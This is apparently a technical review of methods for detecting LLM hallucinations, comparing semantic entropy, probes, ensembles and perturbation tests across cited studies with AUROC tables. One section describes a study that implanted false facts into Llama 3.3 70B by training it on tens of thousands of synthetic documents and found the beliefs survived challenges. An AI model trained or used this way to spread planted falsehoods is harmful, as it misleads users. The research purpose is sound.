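*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* sorts wrong answers by whether any equivalent prompt corrects them. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, another set of short factual questions. They varied the wording of each question, its accompanying instruction and the decoding settings. In a second version, they also invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The table shows how the errors divided when they used ten paraphrases.

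| Kind of error | Without the invitation | With the invitation |
|---|---|---|
| At least one variation gives the right answer | 62% | 64% |
| Every variation gives a wrong answer | 36% | 4% |
| No variation gives the right answer, but at least one expresses doubt | 2% | 32% |

About a third of the errors therefore persisted through every change of wording when the model wasn't invited to admit doubt. The fall from 36% to 4% is less encouraging than it looks, because one expression of doubt among all the variations is enough to move an error to the last row. The percentages also cover only wrong answers, so they don't show how often the same invitation leads a model to express doubt about a right one.

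Some of the 62% may be due to luck. Ten paraphrases, three instructions and five decoding settings make 150 combinations. A model that guessed correctly 2% of the time would have a 95% chance of getting at least one right answer in 150 independent attempts. However, for the typical error in this group, the model answered correctly on well over 2% of the paraphrases, so luck probably doesn't explain most of them.

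The 36% isn't quite the share of stable errors either. More paraphrases might correct some of the errors, and a model that is wrong every time may give different wrong answers, which a test that looks for any change could catch.

The paper calls the recurring errors "confabulations", a word Farquhar and colleagues use for wrong answers that vary. Their sotorasib example would not be a confabulation in the newer scheme, because the model sometimes answers correctly. Yarin Gal, a computer scientist at Oxford, is an author of both papers, so readers can't tell which meaning applies from an author's name.

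Recurring errors weren't always harder to detect. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed an average of 34% of them and 36% of the errors that some variation corrected. But among the 4% of errors that the model still asserted when it could have said "I don't know", the detectors missed 50%. The detectors differed widely, so these averages are a poor guide to any one of them. Only methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected a meaningful share of the recurring errors, about 20%. This fits Tong and colleagues' advice to use external evidence when a model has learned something false.

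### Making a false claim stable on purpose

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, show that training can make a false claim stable. They had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated an invented fact as true, such as news articles and textbook passages, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them together with ordinary web pages. They did this for 24 false facts, one at a time, and then challenged the model in several ways:

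- They told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles.
- They asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the false fact.
- They had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact over four turns of conversation.

After training on false facts, the model still asserted most of them under all three challenges, and sometimes argued for them in its replies to Claude. When the researchers put a false fact in the prompt instead, the model often stopped asserting it.

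The main exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but labelled it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues had less trouble training models to accept plausible false claims, such as a false report about a golfer's career.

The experiment shows that a false claim can withstand strong challenges if the model has seen it in many contexts and it conflicts with little else the model has learned. It doesn't show how common stable errors are, because few ordinary errors are supported by 40,000 documents.

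### Do confident errors drift or stay put?

Gautam and colleagues expect false claims to drift towards nearby facts when disturbed. Liew and colleagues define the hardest errors as false answers for which a small disturbance barely changes the model's output. Both groups present their work as a remedy for confident errors, so their theories appear to contradict each other.

The two papers are easier to reconcile than they look. Liew and colleagues give a definition, but it doesn't specify how many errors meet it. If only 5% of false claims met it, most false claims could still drift. The two teams also test different models. Liew and colleagues disturb the model that made the error, while Gautam and colleagues use a separate model trained only on true claims. A mistake that is ingrained in a chatbot may well change in a separate model that never learned it.

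Researchers still disagree about what happens when a model reconstructs its own confident errors. If Gautam and colleagues are right, these errors should change meaning more often than true claims made with the same confidence. If Liew and colleagues are right, both kinds of claim should usually keep their meaning under small disturbances and differ only in their gradients.

Researchers could test the drift and sharpness theories against each other by pairing each confident error with a true answer from the same model. The two answers in a pair should have the same probability and concern equally well-known subjects, since otherwise the test might only separate rare facts from famous ones. The researchers would then add increasing noise to both answers and have the same model reconstruct them, while an entailment critic recorded when each meaning changed. If the errors changed at lower noise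 levels than the true answers, that would support the drift theory. If both changed at similar noise levels but the errors had larger changes in gradient, that would support the sharpness theory. If neither measure separated them, both theories would be wrong about confident errors, which are the ones that matter most.

The method of Slocum and colleagues would allow an even cleaner comparison. Researchers could train a model on equal numbers of documents about a false fact and about a true one that was absent from its earlier training data. If the model's claims about the two were equally stable, stability would reflect what the model was trained on rather than what is true.

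The existing evidence points to something in between. Most of the confident errors in *HACK* changed with the prompt, while the diffusion model LLaDA tended to restore its own wrong Sudoku digits. Neither experiment used matched pairs. The results for implanted facts suggest that a false claim is unstable if it conflicts with other things the model has learned, and stable otherwise.

### What a flag is worth

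Even if false claims change much more often than true ones, most of the claims that change may be true. Suppose 10% of a model's claims are false, and a test flags 70% of the false claims and 20% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 claims, the test flags 70 of the 100 false ones and 180 of the 900 true ones, so only 28% of the 250 flagged claims are false.

This would be a fairly good test by the standards of the field. Its AUROC would be 0.5 + (0.7 − 0.2)/2 = 0.75, higher than the 0.725 that Gautam and colleagues report for their hybrid score on FEVER. But true claims outnumber false ones by nine to one. Gautam and colleagues used equal numbers of each. That is a reasonable way to compare detectors, but it makes a flag look much more reliable than it would be in ordinary use.

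| Share of claims that are false | Flagged claims that are false | Unflagged claims that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78% | 27% |
| 10% | 28% | 4% |
| 2% | 7% | 0.8% |

The same test therefore becomes less useful for flagging false claims when models make fewer mistakes. If 10% of claims are false, the test must flag false claims at nine times the rate of true ones or more for at least half of the flagged claims to be false. A test that catches 70% of the false claims would have to flag no more than about 8% of the true ones.

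If 10% of 1,000 claims were false, a program that deleted every flagged claim would remove 70 false claims and 180 true ones, and would leave 30 false claims in place. It makes more sense to use the flags to decide which claims to look up. Checking the 250 flagged claims against a reliable source would find 70 errors, compared with about 25 from checking 250 claims at random.

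## Does combining the signals help in practice?

Adding a second detector can improve the list of claims to look up, but only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose semantic entropy is 0 for 30% of a model's false answers and 60% of its true ones. AUROC compares each false answer with each true one, so 18% of these pairs are tied at 0, and each tie counts as half a correct pair. If a probe orders 75% of the tied pairs correctly, using it only to break ties adds 0.18 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.045 to the AUROC. Another measure of agreement among samples would add almost nothing, even if its own AUROC were high, because the samples for these answers all agree.

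*Grounding Probes* (2026) combines a probe with a detector that scores individual tokens, and tests them on answers that should follow from a source. A blend of the two had an overall AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the probe and 0.864 for the token detector. The token detector did slightly better than the probe on text written from structured data (0.897, compared with 0.880), and the probe did much better on summaries (0.838, compared with 0.746).

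### Choosing the weights

A combined score is usually a weighted average or the output of a logistic regression, a simple classifier that learns a weight for each detector from answers marked right or wrong. The weights should come from answers outside the final test set, because tuning on the test answers inflates the result, as it may have done for the DiffuTruth hybrid. In *Grounding Probes*, the token detector's F1 was 0.792. The blend reached 0.820 with a tuned weight but only 0.804 with equal weights, so tuning accounts for more than half of the gain.

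If one of the combined signals is itself trained, the training data needs a further split. A probe has thousands of inputs, so its scores are much more accurate on the answers it was trained on than on new ones, and a combiner that learns from those scores will give the probe too much weight. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) avoids this by scoring each training answer with a probe trained on other answers. Questions about the same document also have to go all in training or all in test. In one of Wang's collections, dividing them between the two inflated AUROC by up to 0.03.

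### Adding a correctness probe to entropy

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, combined semantic entropy with a probe to catch confident errors. They tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and MedicalQA (medical multiple-choice questions rewritten as open-ended ones). They sampled answers, computed semantic entropy as Farquhar and colleagues did, and had a language model mark each main answer right or wrong. The probe uses the tested model's activations just before it starts to answer to estimate the probability that the answer will be correct. A logistic regression combines this estimate with the entropy.

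Many of Qwen's answers on TriviaQA, both right and wrong, had an entropy of 0, but the probe gave these answers different scores. The correlation between entropy and the probe's score on TriviaQA was only 0.34 to 0.54, depending on the model, which suggests that combining them could help. The table gives the AUROC on the 150 test questions from each collection.

| Questions | Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both |
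|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| TriviaQA | Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |
| BioASQ | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.737 | 0.669 | 0.702 |
| BioASQ | Qwen3 4B | 0.717 | 0.709 | 0.722 |
| BioASQ | Gemma 3 4B | 0.777 | 0.746 | 0.761 |
| BioASQ | Ministral 8B | 0.811 | 0.759 | 0.791 |
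| MedicalQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.688 | 0.642 | 0.666 |
| MedicalQA | Qwen3 4B | 0.648 | 0.671 | 0.681 |
| MedicalQA | Gemma 3 4B | 0.701 | 0.755 | 0.789 |
| MedicalQA | Ministral 8B | 0.772 | 0.569 | 0.628 |

Adding the probe to semantic entropy raised AUROC in only five of the twelve cases, and never for Llama or Ministral. Many of the differences could be due to chance, given the size of the test sets. Phillips and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, which is more accurate for the baselines that need less compute. When they added the probe to the answer's average token log-probability, AUROC rose in ten of the twelve cases, by about 0.09 on average over all twelve. But the probe alone beat the log-probability by about 0.08, so combining the two improved very little on the probe alone.

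The worst result suggests a fault in the combiner. For Ministral on MedicalQA, entropy alone scored 0.772 and the combination scored 0.628, although the combiner could have kept the 0.772 by giving the probe no weight. Phillips and colleagues trained the combiner on the probe's scores for answers the probe had already been trained on, which they acknowledge introduces a mild bias. This bias probably made the combiner rely too heavily on the probe, so a combiner trained on separate answers might do better.

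### Abstaining at a fixed error limit

Phillips and colleagues also tested whether each score could be used to keep the error rate within a stated limit. The system answered only when the score was below a threshold. For a limit of 10%, for example, they used 150 separate questions to choose the highest threshold at which no more than 10% of the given answers were wrong. They then measured the gap between the limit and the actual error rate on the test questions, and averaged it over limits from 5% to 30%.

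A good AUROC doesn't guarantee a small gap. For Gemma on TriviaQA, entropy and the probe had the same AUROC, 0.752, but the average gap was 21.5 percentage points with entropy and 7.4 with the probe. For Qwen on TriviaQA, adding the probe to entropy raised AUROC from 0.844 to 0.910 but widened the gap from 4.5 to 7.7 points.

AUROC gives every pair of right and wrong answers the same weight, while meeting a strict error limit depends on the few answers that look safest. Suppose a model gives 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones. Of these, 340 right answers and 60 wrong ones have an entropy of 0, and entropy ranks the rest with an AUROC of 0.8. The overall AUROC is then a respectable 0.82. But any threshold that accepts an answer accepts all 400 with an entropy of 0, and 15% of those are wrong, so the system can only meet a 5% error limit by never answering. A probe that separated the 60 errors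 from the 340 right answers would let the system answer within the limit.

In the experiments, adding the probe to semantic entropy narrowed the gap in five of the twelve cases, and AUROC rose in only two of those five. But the gap is an imperfect measure, because an error rate well below the limit counts as a miss and a system that never answers is treated as having the model's overall error rate. These rules matter most on MedicalQA, where the models answered only 17% to 23% of the questions correctly.

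The samples are also too small to support strict limits on the error rate. If 50 answers pass a threshold and 2 are wrong, the observed error rate is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. Anyone who has to promise an error rate of at most 5% needs far more graded answers.

### Does a combination catch confident errors?

Wang scored confident errors separately. Three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters answered numerical questions about company filings, so most mistakes were in reading and calculation rather than general knowledge. An answer counted as confident if eight further samples all agreed with it. On FinQA, the larger of two collections, 15% to 23% of the confident answers were wrong. The table gives the AUROC on these confident answers.

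| Model | Best confidence measure | Four confidence measures combined | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.755 |

Combining P(True) with three scores based on token probabilities helped very little, presumably because all four scores miss many of the same errors. The probe did clearly better, but some of its score may reflect surface features of the text, since a probe on a model with random, untrained parameters still reached an AUROC of 0.625 in a smaller trial on all answers. Training the probes on one collection and testing them on the other lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16.

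Wang then considered a reviewer who can check only 20% of the answers. For Qwen, ranking by the probe caught 45% of all errors and 40% of the confident ones, while P(True) caught 37% and 23%. Wang also tried splitting the reviewer's time between answers with low confidence scores and answers the probe flagged as suspicious. For Llama, this caught slightly more errors overall than the probe alone (40% versus 38%) but far fewer confident ones (16% versus 26%), because the chosen split assigned 80% of the reviewer's time to low-confidence answers. Tuning a combination on all errors can therefore make it worse at catching confident ones.

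### Tuned ensembles

Bouchard and Chauhan tuned weighted averages of confidence measures for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, using 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. They searched for the weights that gave the best AUROC or F1 on four-fifths of the graded answers, then tested them on the remaining fifth. They repeated this until each fifth had been the test set once.

On Gemini's answers, the ensemble ranked first or second by AUROC on four of the six collections. By F1, it beat the best single measure only on GSM8K (0.62 against 0.58), tied on two collections and lost by 0.01 to 0.04 on the other three. F1 here measures how well a method identifies right answers, not wrong ones. The comparison favors the single measures, because the best one varied between collections and a user wouldn't know it in advance. The main benefit of an ensemble may be that the user avoids picking a poor measure.

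Filtering by confidence helped but left many errors. On NQ-Open, keeping only the answers that the best black-box measure scored above 0.6 raised Gemini's accuracy from 28% to 63%.

### Are there tests of both families on the same claims?

The ensembles contained no perturbation tests. There is little direct evidence on combining perturbation tests with confidence measures, apart from the gain that Tong and colleagues got on GSM8K by adding keyword perturbation to SelfCheckGPT. Neither of the two broad comparisons that could have provided more evidence includes a perturbation test.

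Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, score single claims without using evidence, as DiffuTruth does. They tested 18 methods with three open models on nine collections of claims, some written by people and others by programs or language models. They left out methods based on repeated sampling, which need the question that led to the claim.

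INTRA, the paper's own method, combines signals from the model's middle layers. It trains a classifier on each of these layers, then uses a separate part of the training data to set each layer's weight. INTRA had the best mean AUROC, 0.733, compared with 0.720 for asking the model to reason about the claim and state a score, and 0.688 for the probability of the claim's words. GPT-4.1 scored 0.840 as a fact-checker, so using a much stronger model helped more than any of these methods.

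*HalluScan* compares six detectors on 600 answers from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The model's own rating of its answer did best, with an AUROC of 0.688, and semantic entropy scored 0.527. But these figures pool three collections in which 93%, 74% and 2.5% of the answers were wrong. The last collection consists of multiple-choice questions, and a program that flagged every answer outside it would score about 0.87 without assessing any individual answer.

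*HalluScan* also reverses the scores of three detectors because they tended to rate right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. A user would need answers already marked right or wrong to make that correction. To save computation, the paper proposes a program that sends low-risk answers to a detector that uses little computation and the rest to detectors that use more. The program's estimated AUROC of 0.634 is a weighted average of the separate detectors' AUROCs, so it doesn't show how well the combination would work.

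### How labels change the ranking

A detector's score also depends on how researchers decide which answers are wrong. Many use ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with the reference answer. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) compared ROUGE's labels with those of GPT-4o-mini. They had people label 200 answers, including many on which ROUGE and GPT-4o-mini disagreed. Agreement with the human labels was 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.14 for ROUGE. The table gives the AUROC of four detectors on Mistral-7B's answers to NQ-Open under each set of labels. Effective rank and EigenScore both measure the spread of the model's activations.

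| Detector | ROUGE labels | GPT-4o-mini labels |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity (from token probabilities) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy moves from last place to first. Perplexity's score falls by 31%, though the paper gives the fall as 45.9% because it divides the difference by the new score instead of the original one.

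Answer length probably explains much of the change. ROUGE consistently marked answers of more than 100 tokens as wrong, whether or not they were, so a detector that mostly tracked length appeared accurate. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Length does help identify wrong answers, which tended to be longer. In a test with example answers in the prompt and labels from GPT-4o-mini, the average length of Mistral's sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713, close to semantic entropy's 0.732.

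A combiner trained on ROUGE labels could therefore learn to penalise long answers, and combining two detectors that both track length would add little. EPGS, the gradient test that did best with BERTScore labels, had weaker results with word-counting labels. Janiak and colleagues also found that BERTScore matched GPT-4o-mini's labels less well than ROUGE did, which is a reason to take those weaker results seriously.

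### What each method needs

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors under the same conditions. Access to a model's internals raised the best achievable scores but didn't reliably improve detection. Gathering the evidence for a detector to score often took up most of the time.

The table compares the main methods. A backward pass, which computes gradients, usually takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary run over the same text.

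| Method | Extra model runs | Backward passes | Access to the model | Marked answers for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | None | Probabilities | No |
| Stated confidence | None or one | None | Text | No |
| P(True) | One | None | Probabilities | No |
| SelfCheckGPT or semantic entropy by counting | About 4 to 20 answers, plus a critic | None | Text | No |
| Probe | None | None | Activations | Yes |
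| DiffuTruth | 50 steps of a separate diffusion model, plus a critic | None | Text | True claims only |
| CONFACTCHECK | About four for a short answer | None | Text; probabilities for the last step | No |
| Rewording the question | At least one answer per wording | None | Text | No |
| Keyword perturbation | One per phrase tested, in two rounds | None in the full version | Embeddings, probabilities and activations | Yes |
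| Noise in the activations | About ten answers | None | Activations | Only to set the noise |
| EPGS | Two | Two | Gradients | No |
| CCPS | Output layer only | Output layer only | Activations and output weights | Yes |

A user of a closed model can run any method that needs only text. Token probabilities are available only if the provider supplies them, and Bouchard and Chauhan couldn't get them for GPT-3.5. Methods that use activations or gradients need a model's weights, but a separate open model can sometimes provide these by reading the closed model's text, much as the verifier does in the cross-model probe. *Grounding Probes* reports an AUROC of 0.915 for its blend when the probe reads a model with 3 billion parameters, which takes about 60 milliseconds. That test supplied the source for each answer. Without a source, the probe has to rely on what the smaller model has learned, which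 may include the same mistake as the answer.
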